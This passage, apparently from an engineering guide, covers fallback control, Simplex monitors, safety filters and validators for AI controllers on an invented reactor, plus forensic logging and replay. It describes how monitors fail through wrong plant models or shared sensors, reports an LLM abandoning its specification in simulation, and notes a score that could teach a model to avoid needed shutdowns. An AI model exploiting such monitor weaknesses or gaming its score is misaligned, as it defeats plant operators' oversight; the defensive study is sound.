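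A trip is the surest protection, but it has its own risks. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, points out that a shutdown interrupts production and exposes the plant to shutdown and start-up transients, when process-safety incidents are concentrated. This is a good reason to take the model out of control early, but it doesn't justify raising or bypassing the 95 °C limit to give another remedy more time.

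### How long people have to switch

The reactor keeps warming after a switch because the jacket is still hot. The drill assumed a further rise of 1.5 °C. For planning, 4 °C is a more cautious figure that allows for heat from the reaction, and the plant adds 1 °C as a margin for error. The latest safe temperature for switching is then:

95 − 4 − 1 = 90 °C

At 0.5 °C per minute, the fault raises the temperature from 80 °C to 90 °C in 20 minutes. We assume people take 11 minutes from the first alert to the switch. The drill team took 6 minutes, but they knew an exercise was coming.

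| | Alert from the cumulative-sum test | Alert from the 88 °C alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Minute 3 | Minute 16 |
| Switch | Minute 14, at 87 °C | Minute 27, at 93.5 °C |
| Peak | 91 °C | 97.5 °C without the trip, which acts at 95 °C |
| Time to spare before minute 20 | 6 minutes | None (7 minutes late) |

With the later alert, even the drill team would switch too late, at 91 °C. The contents would then heat up by another 4 °C and reach the trip temperature.

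Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, use the term recovery margin for the physical room and time that remain when a plant detects a problem. They developed the idea for attacks, but it applies equally to a faulty model. If the margin is too small, the correct procedure fails even when it follows a correct alarm. Abbas et al. also warn that a recovery action can become unsafe. For example, where several vessels share a cooling supply, extra demand from one reactor could leave another short of cooling.

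A detector's value therefore depends on the recovery that follows detection. Cutting the response from 11 minutes to 8 would save as much time as detecting the fault 3 minutes sooner, and might be cheaper.

Some faults will heat the contents too quickly for people to respond in time, even with the early alert. At 1 °C a minute, the contents would reach 90 °C in 10 minutes, before an 11-minute response could finish. The fastest heating rate people could handle is about 0.7 °C a minute, and probably lower, because a faster fault would also cause a larger rise after the switch. The plant needs an automatic switch for faults above this limit.

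### How the fallback controller should start

The 4 °C estimate depends on the state in which the PID controller takes over. Ignoring the derivative term, suppose the controller calculates the jacket setpoint as:

output = 2 × error + integral term

In normal operation the error is zero, so the integral term equals the normal jacket setpoint of 85 °C.

Engineers usually want a "bumpless" transfer, in which the new controller's first output equals the old one's last. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes switching from manual to automatic control by storing the recent manual commands in the controller's memory before closing the loop. If the controller has an integral term and the measurement stays constant during this time, the controller's first output will equal the last manual command. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) uses a similar method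 to switch between two turbine controllers. It chooses the incoming controller's starting state so that the output it would have produced in the past matches, as closely as possible, the command the turbine actually received.

At minute 14, the contents are at 87 °C, so the error is 80 − 87 = −7 °C. The optimiser's last setpoint was 99 °C. The operator could start the PID controller in either of two ways:

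- To match the last setpoint, the integral term has to be 99 + 14 = 113 °C. The controller's first output is then 99 °C, which continues the harmful command.
- If the integral term starts at its normal value of 85 °C, the first output is 85 − 14 = 71 °C, and the jacket starts to cool the contents.

Matching stores the optimiser's error in the integral term, which takes time to unwind. At a rate of 0.1 °C a minute for each degree of error, that term would at first fall by 0.7 °C a minute. After ten minutes the controller would still set a jacket temperature target of about 92 °C, unless the contents had warmed further and caused a stronger correction.

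The problem is harder to notice if the jacket normally removes heat. Suppose the same reactor sometimes makes another product, whose reaction gives off so much heat that the jacket normally runs at 55 °C. The optimiser has raised the jacket setpoint to 62 °C, and the contents are again at 87 °C.

| | Usual product | Heat-releasing product |
|---|---|---|
| Normal jacket setpoint | 85 °C | 55 °C |
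| Optimiser's last output | 99 °C | 62 °C |
| Integral term after matching | 113 °C | 76 °C |
| First output after matching | 99 °C | 62 °C |
| First output from the normal integral term | 71 °C | 41 °C |

With a command of 62 °C, the jacket is 25 °C cooler than the contents, which is the same gap as in normal operation (80 − 55), so it removes only the usual amount of heat. The hotter reaction probably gives off more than that, so an operator could mistake the command for a safe one. If the controller starts from the normal integral term, it commands a gap of 46 °C.

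Smooth transfer suits planned changes because the last setpoint was good and a jump would disturb a steady process. After a model failure, staff need to discard the last setpoint. The 4 °C rise, and the 90 °C deadline based on it, assume that the PID controller starts from the normal value. If it started from the model's last setpoint, the rise would be larger, by an amount that depends on the tuning, and a switch at 90 °C might be too late.

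A sudden 28 °C drop in the jacket setpoint could stress the vessel or make some products solidify on the wall, so engineers may want to limit how fast the fallback can change it. That limit must allow faster changes than the optimiser's, because at 1 °C a minute the setpoint would take 28 minutes to fall from 99 to 71 °C.

The "normal" value also has to be chosen carefully, because a fouled jacket normally runs at 90 °C instead of 85 °C. The DCS could store the average jacket setpoint from a recent period when the contents were steady at 80 °C. If the fault is a slow drift, that period would have to end well before the alert, or the average would include part of the drift.

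Operators shouldn't have to work any of this out during an upset. The simplest arrangement is probably two buttons on the DCS screen, one for a planned transfer and one for a model failure, each starting the PID controller in the appropriate state.

### Checking that the switch has worked

A successful switch at 87 °C will still set off the high-temperature alarm, because the contents pass 88 °C about two minutes later. An operator who doesn't expect this may conclude that the fallback has failed and start changing things by hand. It helps if the procedure lists what should happen, in order:

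1. The jacket setpoint drops towards 71 °C, and the DCS refuses any further writes from the optimiser.
2. The jacket temperature starts to fall within a few minutes.
3. The contents warm more slowly, then peak at or below 91 °C.
4. The contents return towards 80 °C, perhaps going slightly below it before they settle.

Each step can fail for a different reason. If the setpoint doesn't move, the optimiser or another program may still have control. If the setpoint drops but the jacket stays hot, the valve may be stuck. If the jacket cools but the contents keep warming past 91 °C, the reaction may be producing more heat than the plan allowed for, and the operator should prepare a shutdown.

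Operators should avoid changing anything else at the same time unless safety requires it, since a second change makes the effect of the first harder to judge. Instinctive remedies can also be wrong for a particular plant. Reducing the feed helps calm a reactor where the reaction of that feed is the main source of heat. But when the invented reactor is making its usual product, the cold feed cools the contents, so reducing it could make them hotter.

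The optimiser's server should stay on but disconnected from the process until someone has saved a copy of its memory. Returning control to the model is not urgent.

### Switching automatically with the Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is control engineers' standard design for running a controller that they can't fully verify. It originated as a way to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines an advanced controller with no safety guarantee, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that selects which of the two controls the system.

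The monitor relies on a recoverable region, the set of process states from which the simple controller can bring the process back without crossing a safety limit. At every check, it determines whether the process would still be inside this region at the next check if the advanced controller kept control. If so, the advanced controller continues; otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

For the reactor, a rough version of the region needs only the temperature *T* and its rate of rise *r* in °C per minute. The 4 °C rise after a switch equals eight minutes of warming at 0.5 °C a minute, so assume that the contents always rise by another 8*r*. With a check every minute and a 1 °C margin below the trip, the optimiser may continue only if:

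*T* + *r* + 8*r* ≤ 94

The first *r* covers the warming before the next check.

| Rate of warming | Last reading that lets the optimiser continue | Automatic switch | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C a minute | 89.5 °C | 90 °C, minute 20 | 94 °C |
| 1 °C a minute | 85 °C | 86 °C, minute 6 | 94 °C |

The monitor can stop the faster fault, which develops too quickly for an 11-minute human response. For the slower fault, it acts later than the people in the earlier example did, because it is designed only to prevent a trip. A plant therefore still needs the early alert, which keeps the peak lower and may save the batch.

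The safety proof goes one check at a time. If the process starts inside the recoverable region, and the monitor lets the advanced controller continue only when the next state will also be inside, then the simple controller can always still recover the process. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the learned component, which could send the worst command within its authority at every step. They do have to prove or assume all of the following:

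- the physical model correctly bounds how fast the process can move;
- the monitor receives the true state of the process;
- the switch finishes within the time allowed;
- the simple controller performs as it did in the proof.

None of this guarantees that the product will be good or that needless switches will be rare. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), who work on mobile robots, note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the advanced controller's freedom depends on how tightly engineers can calculate the region. If engineers can prove recovery only from 84 °C, the monitor has to switch there, even though the PID controller could recover from 90 °C.

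A cautious safe region can greatly reduce performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports a simulated balancing task in which the protected agent stayed safe throughout but scored about 31, while an agent trained by another method scored 152 and was safe 98% of the time. The paper concludes that results in practice depend on the quality of the backup controller and the size of the safe region verified for it. Both are reasons to spend money on the reactor's PID fallback as well as on the monitor.

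The standard design can also hand control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module returns control to the advanced controller once the robot is safe and stable. That suits a robot that has briefly strayed towards an obstacle. After a model failure, however, the same rule could repeatedly return the reactor to the optimiser at 80 °C and let it overheat the contents again. The automatic switch should therefore only take control away from the optimiser, and people should decide when to give it back.

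### Correcting a command instead of replacing the controller

A safety filter leaves the learned component in charge but changes its unsafe commands. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes such a filter as an automatic process that monitors proposed actions and modifies them when necessary, so that the system never enters a state from which failure may be inescapable. Filters commonly look for the permitted command closest to the one proposed:

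minimise (*u* − *u*model)², subject to *u* being safe

Here *u*model is the optimiser's setpoint and *u* is the one the DCS receives. If the optimiser's setpoint is safe, the filter passes it unchanged.

Safety filters differ in how they determine what is safe. Predictive filters simulate the process from its current state. Reachability filters calculate the largest safe region in advance and keep the process inside it. Barrier-function filters limit how fast the process can approach the boundary of a safe region.

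*Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on automated laboratories, gives a barrier function for a chemical reactor:

d*T*/d*t* ≤ γ(*T*max − *T*)

The permitted rate of warming shrinks as the temperature nears the limit. For the invented reactor, take *T*max as 94 °C and γ as 0.05 per minute:

| Contents | Fastest permitted warming |
|---|---|
| 80 °C | 0.70 °C a minute |
| 84 °C | 0.50 °C a minute |
| 90 °C | 0.20 °C a minute |
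| 93 °C | 0.05 °C a minute |

The filter would not act on the 0.5 °C-a-minute fault until the contents reached 84 °C at minute 8, when it would begin to slow the temperature rise. If the optimiser kept commanding more heat, the contents would be at about 92 °C half an hour later and still rising slowly towards 94 °C. This would not cause a trip, but it might ruin the batch. A plant that uses a filter should therefore also switch to the fallback if the filter keeps correcting commands in the same direction.

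This calculation assumes that the filter can change the rate of warming at once, but the jacket stays hot for several minutes. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) covers systems where commands act only indirectly. It states that the guarantee holds only if the filter overrides every command that breaks the constraint and an acceptable command exists in every permitted state. It also notes that less restrictive settings make a filter more short-sighted. With a large γ, the reactor could reach 92 °C while still warming quickly, and by then even the coldest possible jacket might not stop the warming in time.

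Frequent small corrections could also wear out the reactor's hot-fluid valve. Jäger and colleagues list such chattering, or rapid switching back and forth, among the drawbacks of safety filters.

A low selector, an older method, may be good enough for many plants. It is fixed logic that passes on the lower of two setpoints, one from the optimiser and the other from an override controller. On the reactor, the override controller might calculate its setpoint as 85 + 2 × (84 − *T*). In the example fault, both setpoints would be 89 °C at minute 4. After that the override's setpoint would be lower, and the contents would settle at about 83 °C without a detector or a decision by anyone.

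*Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) says that more than 60 years of industrial experience have shown that well-designed selector schemes work well and switch smoothly, but that many theoretical questions about their stability remain open. For a single temperature and a single jacket, that record probably counts for more than a newer method's proof.

### How a wrong plant model or a shared sensor defeats the proof

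A fouled jacket can invalidate the monitor's calculation without causing any visible fault. In the drill example, fouling doubled the temperature rise after the switch. If it also doubles the estimated 4 °C rise to 8 °C, the latest safe switch moves from 90 to 86 °C. A monitor still using the clean-jacket figures would wait until 90 °C, and the contents would be heading for 98 °C when the trip acted. The proof would still be mathematically correct, but it would no longer describe the actual reactor.

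Conventional predictive filters have the same weakness because engineers derive their settings from a model of the process. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by learning the settings directly, but they keep a mathematical structure that lets them certify the filter. They report better safety than conventional filters in numerical tests. But using a learned filter to guard a learned optimiser adds a second component that may need checking whenever the process changes. Measuring the reactor's response to a switch and updating the region after every cleaning is less elegant but easier to audit.

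A shared thermometer is worse, because a fault in it can cause a failure even if the model is perfect. If the reactor thermometer reads 10 °C low, the monitor receives a reading of 80 °C when the contents are at 90 °C. In the example fault, the monitor would not switch until the reading reached 90 °C, when the true temperature would be 100 °C. The trip would have acted long before then. Switching earlier wouldn't help, because the PID fallback uses the same thermometer.

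Two identical thermometers may not be enough, because both could drift for the same reason. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on autonomous systems, notes that duplicates remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design errors, and that using different algorithms or sensing methods reduces the number of shared failures. For the reactor, a heat-balance calculation from the jacket's flow and temperatures would be a useful check, because scale on the thermometer would not affect it.

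### A test on a simulated distillation column

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) reports the closest test of these ideas on a process plant. In this simulation, a language model set the purity targets for a distillation column every five minutes, and conventional controllers worked to those targets. For each proposed target, a gate between the model and the controllers copied the state of the column, simulated the next 30 minutes and checked nine limits. If the simulation crossed a limit, the gate rejected the proposal and kept the last accepted target.

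In some runs the language model caused a simulated disruption by abandoning its purity specification. Without the gate, the accumulated control error in the worst run at one operating point was 11.46. The gate cut it to 0.77, compared with about 0.38 for model predictive control (MPC), a standard form of APC. The gate contained the failure, but the column kept running with a steady offset from its specification.

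A similar gate on the invented reactor would have the same limitation. It would accept each jacket setpoint up to 99 °C, because the contents would settle at 94 °C, and then refuse 100 °C. By then it would have accepted 13 more harmful setpoints after 86 °C. Holding the last accepted setpoint would freeze the jacket at 99 °C, so the gate would need to fall back to the PID controller instead.

Rewriting one line of the model's prompt worked better than the gate in this case. Before Rosenthal made the change, the model abandoned its specification in 6 of 10 runs; afterwards, it did so in none of 10. That is a good reason to repair the model after an incident, but the operator of a live plant can't rely on finding the right line to change in time.

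The gate also refused many proposals because the column's target sat exactly on a safety limit, which even good control crosses from time to time. This accounted for 534 of the gate's 590 interventions in a larger set of 250 runs. Rosenthal still counts 318 harmful proposals that the gate corrected, some of which are evidently among the 534. The equivalent mistake on the reactor would be to run at 80 °C with the gate's limit also set at 80 °C.

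Rosenthal's comparison also raises the question of whether this learned component should have been in control at all. The language model did much better than MPC at reaching new targets away from normal conditions, but its error was about ten times as large as MPC's when rejecting ordinary disturbances. Rosenthal recommends MPC as the default, with a gated language model only where new targets have to be planned. The results come from one simulated column, and the main figures from one language model, so the exact ratios may not carry over to other plants.

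Live deployments would be stronger evidence of how a plant copes when its AI controller stops, but published accounts often focus on savings. Building on earlier work in Google's data centres, DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane tested a reinforcement-learning controller on the cooling systems of two commercial sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%, and lists keeping within constraints as one of the main challenges. The savings show that the controller worked while it was running, but not how well the building would cope if the controller had to stop. A plant considering a similar system should ask the vendor what triggers a handover, which controller takes over and from what starting state, and how often staff have tested the handover under load.

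### Letting a language model plan the recovery

In 2026, several research groups published tests in which language models chose the recovery action. The models proposed operator-level actions, such as a setpoint or a pump change, rather than moving valves directly, and a separate validator decided whether the simulated plant should receive each one.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) explains the two main kinds of validator. A symbolic validator checks a proposal against fixed facts, such as whether a named pump exists and whether the plant's rules permit the next state. It is fast and needs little computation, but it can't predict how the process will respond. For example, it may accept a temperature target that the reactor can't reach because its cooling valve is already fully open. A simulation-based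 validator tests the action on a simulated copy of the plant, which catches that error but takes longer.

In both cases the language model has no authority to act. If the validator rejects a proposal, the model receives the reason and tries again. If the last permitted attempt also fails, a conventional fallback takes over.

In another paper, *From Detection to Action*, the same team (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on a simulated stirred reactor with a fouled cooling system, a weakened pump or a cooling valve stuck nearly shut. Their validator combined simulation with fixed checks on interlocks, limits and recovery time. GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable recovery in 28 of 30 runs, and the older GPT-4o-mini in 23. With the stuck valve, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 10 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 4 of 10. Runs that ended in the conventional fallback counted as failures even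 if the plant kept working, so these figures measure the language model's success and understate the safety of the whole system.

The runs took 43 to 52 seconds on average, during which the invented reactor would warm by less than 0.5 °C. For such a slow process, a bigger limitation than speed is that the monitoring system told the agents which fault had occurred. The validator could also simulate only faults that somebody had modelled beforehand, so neither system would cover a new kind of failure.

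Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, compared validators on a larger simulated plant with a reactor and a distillation column. Of 20 fault scenarios, 18 stopped the plant when no agent intervened. With validated proposals from three of the language models, the number of stops fell to between 5 and 8. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, shows most clearly how much the validator matters:

| Validation of Llama 3.2 3B | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
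|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Fixed checks | 7 |
| Another language model as judge | 15 |

The language-model judge did worse than no validation. This is a strong reason to use fixed checks, which engineers can inspect and test separately, although a result from one small model on one plant doesn't prove that such judges are always harmful. The trials that validated actions by simulation used a simulator that matched the plant exactly, which would not be the case for a real plant with a fouled jacket.

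Alhazmi reports the best headline result, from the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulated chemical plant. Basic control kept the plant within its limits in 24 of 39 episodes. With Claude Sonnet 5 supervising at high reasoning effort, the plant stayed within them in all 39. A validator first checked each action against fixed limits, then, for setpoint changes and reconfigurations, simulated the next six hours using a plant model that did not include the actual disturbance.

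The plant's expert-designed advanced controller matched the language model's containment score of 39 out of 39, and so did a scripted table of rules with the same information, permitted actions and validator as the model. The rules were also cheaper and more predictable. The language model was much better at diagnosis. It named the right cause at some point in all 15 episodes that would otherwise have tripped the plant, while the rule table did so in only 2.

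A validator can pass a series of actions that are each acceptable on their own but treat the wrong problem. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5, running with less reasoning effort, mistook a change in the feed's composition for a sticking valve. It then made a series of setpoint changes, all of which passed validation, and the plant tripped.

These recovery trials test an agent's response to equipment faults, process disturbances and changes of target, but not to another learned component sending bad commands. In that situation the first step is already known, because staff or a monitor can disconnect the optimiser and start the PID controller. The tutorial advises against using a language model where rules already cover the problem, where the possible faults are few enough for deterministic logic, or where the process needs a response within milliseconds. The first two conditions apply to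 the invented reactor's switch to its fallback.

An agent could be more useful once the optimiser is off, for instance when the temperature still won't settle and staff need ideas about the cause. CISA and its partners advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and a slow reactor usually gives an operator time to approve the agent's proposals. The agent must also be able to recommend a shutdown. Vyas and Mercangöz found four scenarios, all with a loss of condenser cooling, in which no single action they evaluated could save the run. Alhazmi's main score counts an orderly shutdown as a failure, the same as a trip, so a model tuned to that score could learn to keep trying to recover the process for too long.

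## Preserving evidence and reconstructing what the model did

Once the reactor is steady on its PID fallback, staff have time to find out why the optimiser overheated it. The quick tests they ran during the upset may suggest a cause, but an investigation has to show that this cause would have produced the harmful setpoints. They can only show this if the plant was already keeping the right records.

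OT standards don't specify those records. IT guidance defines what an incident report should contain, but Vidal and colleagues found that it doesn't address the constraints of OT. CISA and its partners recommend an audit trail with timestamps, inputs and outputs, which is closer to what's needed. That trail would show what the optimiser did, but an investigator would need more information to run the optimiser again.

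### The record that replay needs

Replay means running the recorded model on its recorded inputs to see whether it gives the recorded output. If it does, investigators can change one thing at a time and see how the output responds. Any gap in the record can mislead them:

| Record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model file and its hash | Investigators replay version 4.2 when 4.1 was running |
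| Settings, including targets | A mistyped target of 85 °C looks like an error in the model |
| Preprocessing code | Replay smooths, scales or fills in the readings differently |
| Internal state | A model that depends on earlier readings starts from the wrong point |
| Random seed | A model with built-in randomness gives a different output each time |
| Raw inputs with timestamps | Replay uses values that the model never received |
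| Output before and after limits | The limits hide the size of the model's request |
| Control mode | Investigators blame the optimiser for a period of manual control |
| Operator actions | A setpoint that an operator typed in looks like the model's |

The optimiser's output before limits are applied can be the best clue. In the example fault, the jacket setpoint rises by 1 °C a minute, the most the optimiser's authority allows. The optimiser's own output may have risen at that rate, or it may have jumped from 85 to 110 °C in one minute and been limited to 1 °C a minute. A log of the limited setpoints looks the same in both cases, but a jump suggests a sudden change in an input or a setting, while a slow rise could mean drift.

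Engineers can save the model's internal state once an hour and recalculate it for any minute in between from the recorded inputs, so they don't need to copy it constantly.

All of this is affordable. Suppose a plant records 200 inputs of 8 bytes each, every second:

200 × 8 × 86,400 = 138,240,000 bytes a day

That is 138 MB a day, or about 50 GB a year. Giving every value its own 8-byte timestamp would double that to about 100 GB a year, which still fits on a cheap disk. The hypothetical optimiser reads only three inputs, once a minute, so its input values take up about 35 kB a day.

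Images take up more storage. If the hypothetical oven camera saves one 2 MB picture of each of the 2,000 ovens it photographs a day, it will fill about 1.5 TB a year. A plant might keep every rejected image but only a sample of the rest.

### Standards for AI logging

ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. In June 2026 ISO listed it as in the final steps of production. The European edition may take longer, since the entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gave a publication date of June 2027.

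A separate European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has a record-keeping clause that covers what an event is and how to identify which events to log. In *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), Leon Smith explains that both standards serve Article 12 of the EU's AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a piece by the German engineering association VDE.

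An event log may not be enough to replay the optimiser. It might record a setpoint leaving its normal range, which is what an auditor would want to see, but an investigator also needs data from the uneventful minutes beforehand, because the optimiser's internal state builds up from that data.

### Why the historian is not enough

The optimiser gets its inputs through the historian, but the historian may archive only some of the readings it passes on. To save space, many historians store a value only when it differs from the last stored one by more than a set amount.

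Suppose that amount is 0.5 °C and the contents are warming by 0.1 °C a minute from 80 °C. Suppose also that, near its target, the optimiser behaves roughly like this, before limits:

setpoint = 85 − 2 × (temperature − 80) − 10 × (rise in the last minute)

After four minutes, the archive still holds only the first reading:

| | Live readings | Archived readings |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature at minute 3 | 80.3 °C | 80.0 °C |
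| Temperature at minute 4 | 80.4 °C | 80.0 °C |
| Rise in the last minute | 0.1 °C | 0 °C |
| Optimiser's output | 83.2 °C | 85.0 °C |

Replay from the archive gives an output 1.8 °C higher than the recorded one. An investigator might conclude that someone had altered the model, even though the only fault is in the data. The difference can be much larger for models that make decisions at fixed cut-off values, because a small error may put a reading on the wrong side of a cut-off.

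Some data historians fill gaps by drawing a straight line between stored values, which can give a replayed model information from the future. Suppose the temperature stays at 80 °C for nine minutes and jumps to 81 °C at minute 10. If the historian stored only the values at minutes 0 and 10, a straight line gives 80.5 °C at minute 5. The replayed model would then receive a rising temperature before the jump, when the original model received a constant 80 °C.

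Another error comes from clocks that disagree, which can put events in the wrong order. Suppose cold feed surges at 10:02 and the optimiser correctly adds heat at 10:03. If the clock that timestamps the flow reading is two minutes fast, the surge appears in the log at 10:04, and the optimiser seems to have started heating for no reason.

Archives may also contain values that were backdated or corrected. Laboratory staff might take a sample at 10:00, finish the analysis at 14:00 and file the result under 10:00. A soft sensor replayed from the archive would then receive the result four hours before it existed. A technician might also find that a thermometer reads 10 °C low and correct the past week's data. The corrected values are better for studying the reactor, but they don't show what the optimiser received.

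Recording each input at the point where the model receives it, before preprocessing, solves all of these problems. The log should be on a separate machine, and the optimiser's account should be able to add entries but not change them. The historian is still useful for measurements that the model doesn't use.

### Securing the evidence

*Digital Forensics and Incident Response (DFIR) Framework for Operational Technology (OT)* (Salfati and Pease, 2022), NIST's guide to investigating OT incidents, deals with cyberattacks, but much of it applies to a faulty model. Its most useful advice is to collect data as part of the plant's routine, because investigators cannot recover data that was never recorded. Engineers should install the collection points in advance to avoid making technical changes during an incident.

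Salfati and Pease also recommend taking periodic snapshots of the system as a baseline. For the reactor, a monthly snapshot could hold the controller programs, the optimiser's settings and the range settings of every instrument.

They describe a conflict between investigators, who want time to analyse the data, and plant owners, who want to restart production. They propose collecting as much as possible beforehand, using fast automated tools during the event and doing the rest in a separate laboratory. This works well for the optimiser because investigators can replay it for weeks while the reactor runs on its PID controller.

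Laboratory data are static, and a controller's behaviour can be hard to understand without live signals. A stuck valve, for example, is easier to study while it is still stuck. Salfati and Pease therefore allow for examining a running system under safety supervision.

On the reactor, staff might save the evidence in this order:

1. Copy the memory of the optimiser's server before anyone restarts it.
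2. Stop any automatic deletion of logs.
3. Note how far each clock is from a reference clock, before anyone corrects it.
4. Photograph valve positions and local displays.
5. Copy the model, its settings and the DCS configuration, and calculate a hash of each copy.
6. Record who holds each copy and who has opened it.

Investigators should capture memory first because a restart erases it. They should work on copies and leave the originals unchanged. After a serious incident, the law may restrict changes to the system until the authorities have been informed.

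Well-meant repairs can also damage evidence. Salfati and Pease warn that because so many groups work on an OT system, someone may act without telling the others. They suggest a situation room where staff keep a shared timeline.

### Building one timeline

A hypothetical incident shows how the investigation might go. A technician replaces a reactor's feed-flow meter during production. The true flow stays at 10 cubic metres an hour, but the new meter reads 14. The optimiser adds heat as if more cold feed were entering the reactor.

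| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:58 | DCS signal record | The flow reading returns after a gap, at 14 instead of 10 |
| 10:01 | Optimiser's log | Output before limits jumps from 85 to 110 °C |
| 10:01 | DCS log | Jacket setpoint rises to 86 °C, then by 1 °C a minute |
| 10:03 | Alarm log | Cumulative-sum alert, with the contents at 81.5 °C |
| 10:14 | Operator's record | Switch to the PID fallback, at 87 °C |
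| About 10:30 | Trip sensor | Contents peak at 91 °C |

The gap in the electronic signal gives a better time for the meter replacement than the technician's handwritten note, which records it as "about 10:05". If that time were exact, the new meter would have been installed after the fault began and could not have caused it. Investigators can also line up the clocks using events that appear in two logs, such as a setpoint that the optimiser sends and the DCS receives.

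### Replaying the model and substituting inputs

Investigators start by replaying the optimiser on the exact inputs it received. If the recorded output at 10:10 was 110 °C, the replay should give the same value, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. If it gives 97 °C, part of the record is missing or wrong, and further experiments would be unreliable.

Next they replace one group of inputs at a time with independently measured values. A group consists of inputs that share an instrument, cable or data path, because those can fail together. The invented results at 10:10 are:

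| Inputs | Output before limits |
|---|---|
| All as recorded | 110 °C |
| Reactor temperature from the trip sensor | 110 °C |
| Jacket temperature from a separate thermometer | 109 °C |
| Feed flow from the falling level in the feed tank | 76 °C |

Only the corrected flow lowers the output. At 10:10 the contents were at 85 °C, so a jacket at 76 °C would have cooled them.

Replacing one group of inputs at a time can miss a double fault. If a model uses the lower of two thermometer readings and both thermometers read low, correcting only one changes little. Investigators can test every combination, which takes 2³ = 8 replays for three groups. Ten groups would need 1,024 replays, which is still a small job for a computer if the model is fast.

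A substituted value can also create a combination of inputs that was absent from the model's training data, and this alone may make the output odd. The *T*² and SPE tests that engineers use for detection can flag these combinations.

### Testing the explanation in a simulator

The replay at 10:10 can't show what would have happened with a correct flow reading from the start. By then, nine minutes of bad setpoints had already heated the jacket and the contents, so the replay uses temperatures the optimiser would never have received. To find out, investigators connect the model to a plant simulator and let each setpoint affect the next reading.

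| Simulated run from 10:00 | Contents at 10:14 |
|---|---|
| Optimiser with the faulty flow reading | 87 °C |
| Optimiser with the correct flow | 80 °C |
| PID controller with the faulty flow reading | 80 °C |

The simulator has to reproduce the real incident before engineers rely on its other runs. Here it correctly gives 87 °C. If it had been set up with a fouled jacket, it would have given 83.5 °C, and engineers would have had to correct the simulator before using the other runs.

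The PID controller is unaffected because it doesn't use the feed flow. Reading the feed flow lets the optimiser act before cold feed cools the reactor's contents, but it also exposes the reactor to faults in one more instrument.

Investigators then compare the inputs with the training data. If those data cover flows from 6 to 11 cubic metres an hour, a reading of 14 is well outside the range. Investigators can replay the optimiser with readings from 10 to 14 in steps of 0.5. If the output stays sensible up to 11 but jumps soon after, the model tolerates small meter errors but fails on values outside its training range. This suggests repairing both the meter and the way the optimiser handles such values.

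The remaining step is to trace the last change to each of the model, the plant and the data. Version 4.2 of the optimiser has been running since March. If version 4.1 also gives 110 °C on the same inputs, the update didn't cause the fault and rollback wouldn't have prevented it. The new meter is a change to the plant. Its full-scale signal means 20 cubic metres an hour, but the DCS still converts it to 28, the range of the old meter, so every reading is 40% too high even though the meter works correctly.

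The most recent change may have caused the disruption, but its timing alone is weak evidence because coincidences are common. In a plant that makes three changes a week at random times, there is a 35% chance that at least one took place in the 24 hours before any given moment. This is why the substitution and simulator results matter.

### Separating the trigger from the failed safeguards

The wrong range setting triggered the invented incident, but correcting it would prevent only an exact repeat. Investigators should also ask why the fault could heat the reactor for 13 minutes. Nobody compared the new meter with the tank level. The optimiser accepted a reading outside its training range, and nothing limited the total change it could make per hour. The response took 11 minutes after the first alert.

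A fatal crash in 2018 shows how much investigators can learn from good logs. In Tempe, Arizona, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. As in a model-caused disruption at a plant, no broken part explained the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no relevant defect in its mechanical inspection, and the driving system had reported no sensor or system failure.

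At the board's request, Uber provided a playback of the recorded sensor and vehicle data, and investigators built a timeline from it:

| Seconds before impact | What the driving system recorded |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Laser sensor detects an unknown object, with a predicted path of "static" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classified as a vehicle, then alternating between vehicle and unknown |
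| 2.6 | Classified as a bicycle, again static |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane, with a plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle fully in the car's path, so an emergency, and braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |

The classifications explain why the car didn't brake in time. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that the woman was crossing. It also couldn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. If the log had held only speeds and braking commands, investigators would have known that the car failed to brake but not why. A plant should likewise log its models' intermediate results, such as an estimated purity that the optimiser uses to choose a setpoint.

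The NTSB checked the log against other evidence. The log's data on the car's motion agreed with Volvo's own recorders, which covered 8 to 15 seconds around the impact. The safety operator said she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction, and her phone had been streaming a television show. The dashcam video made the road look much darker than investigators found it when they visited at the same time of night.

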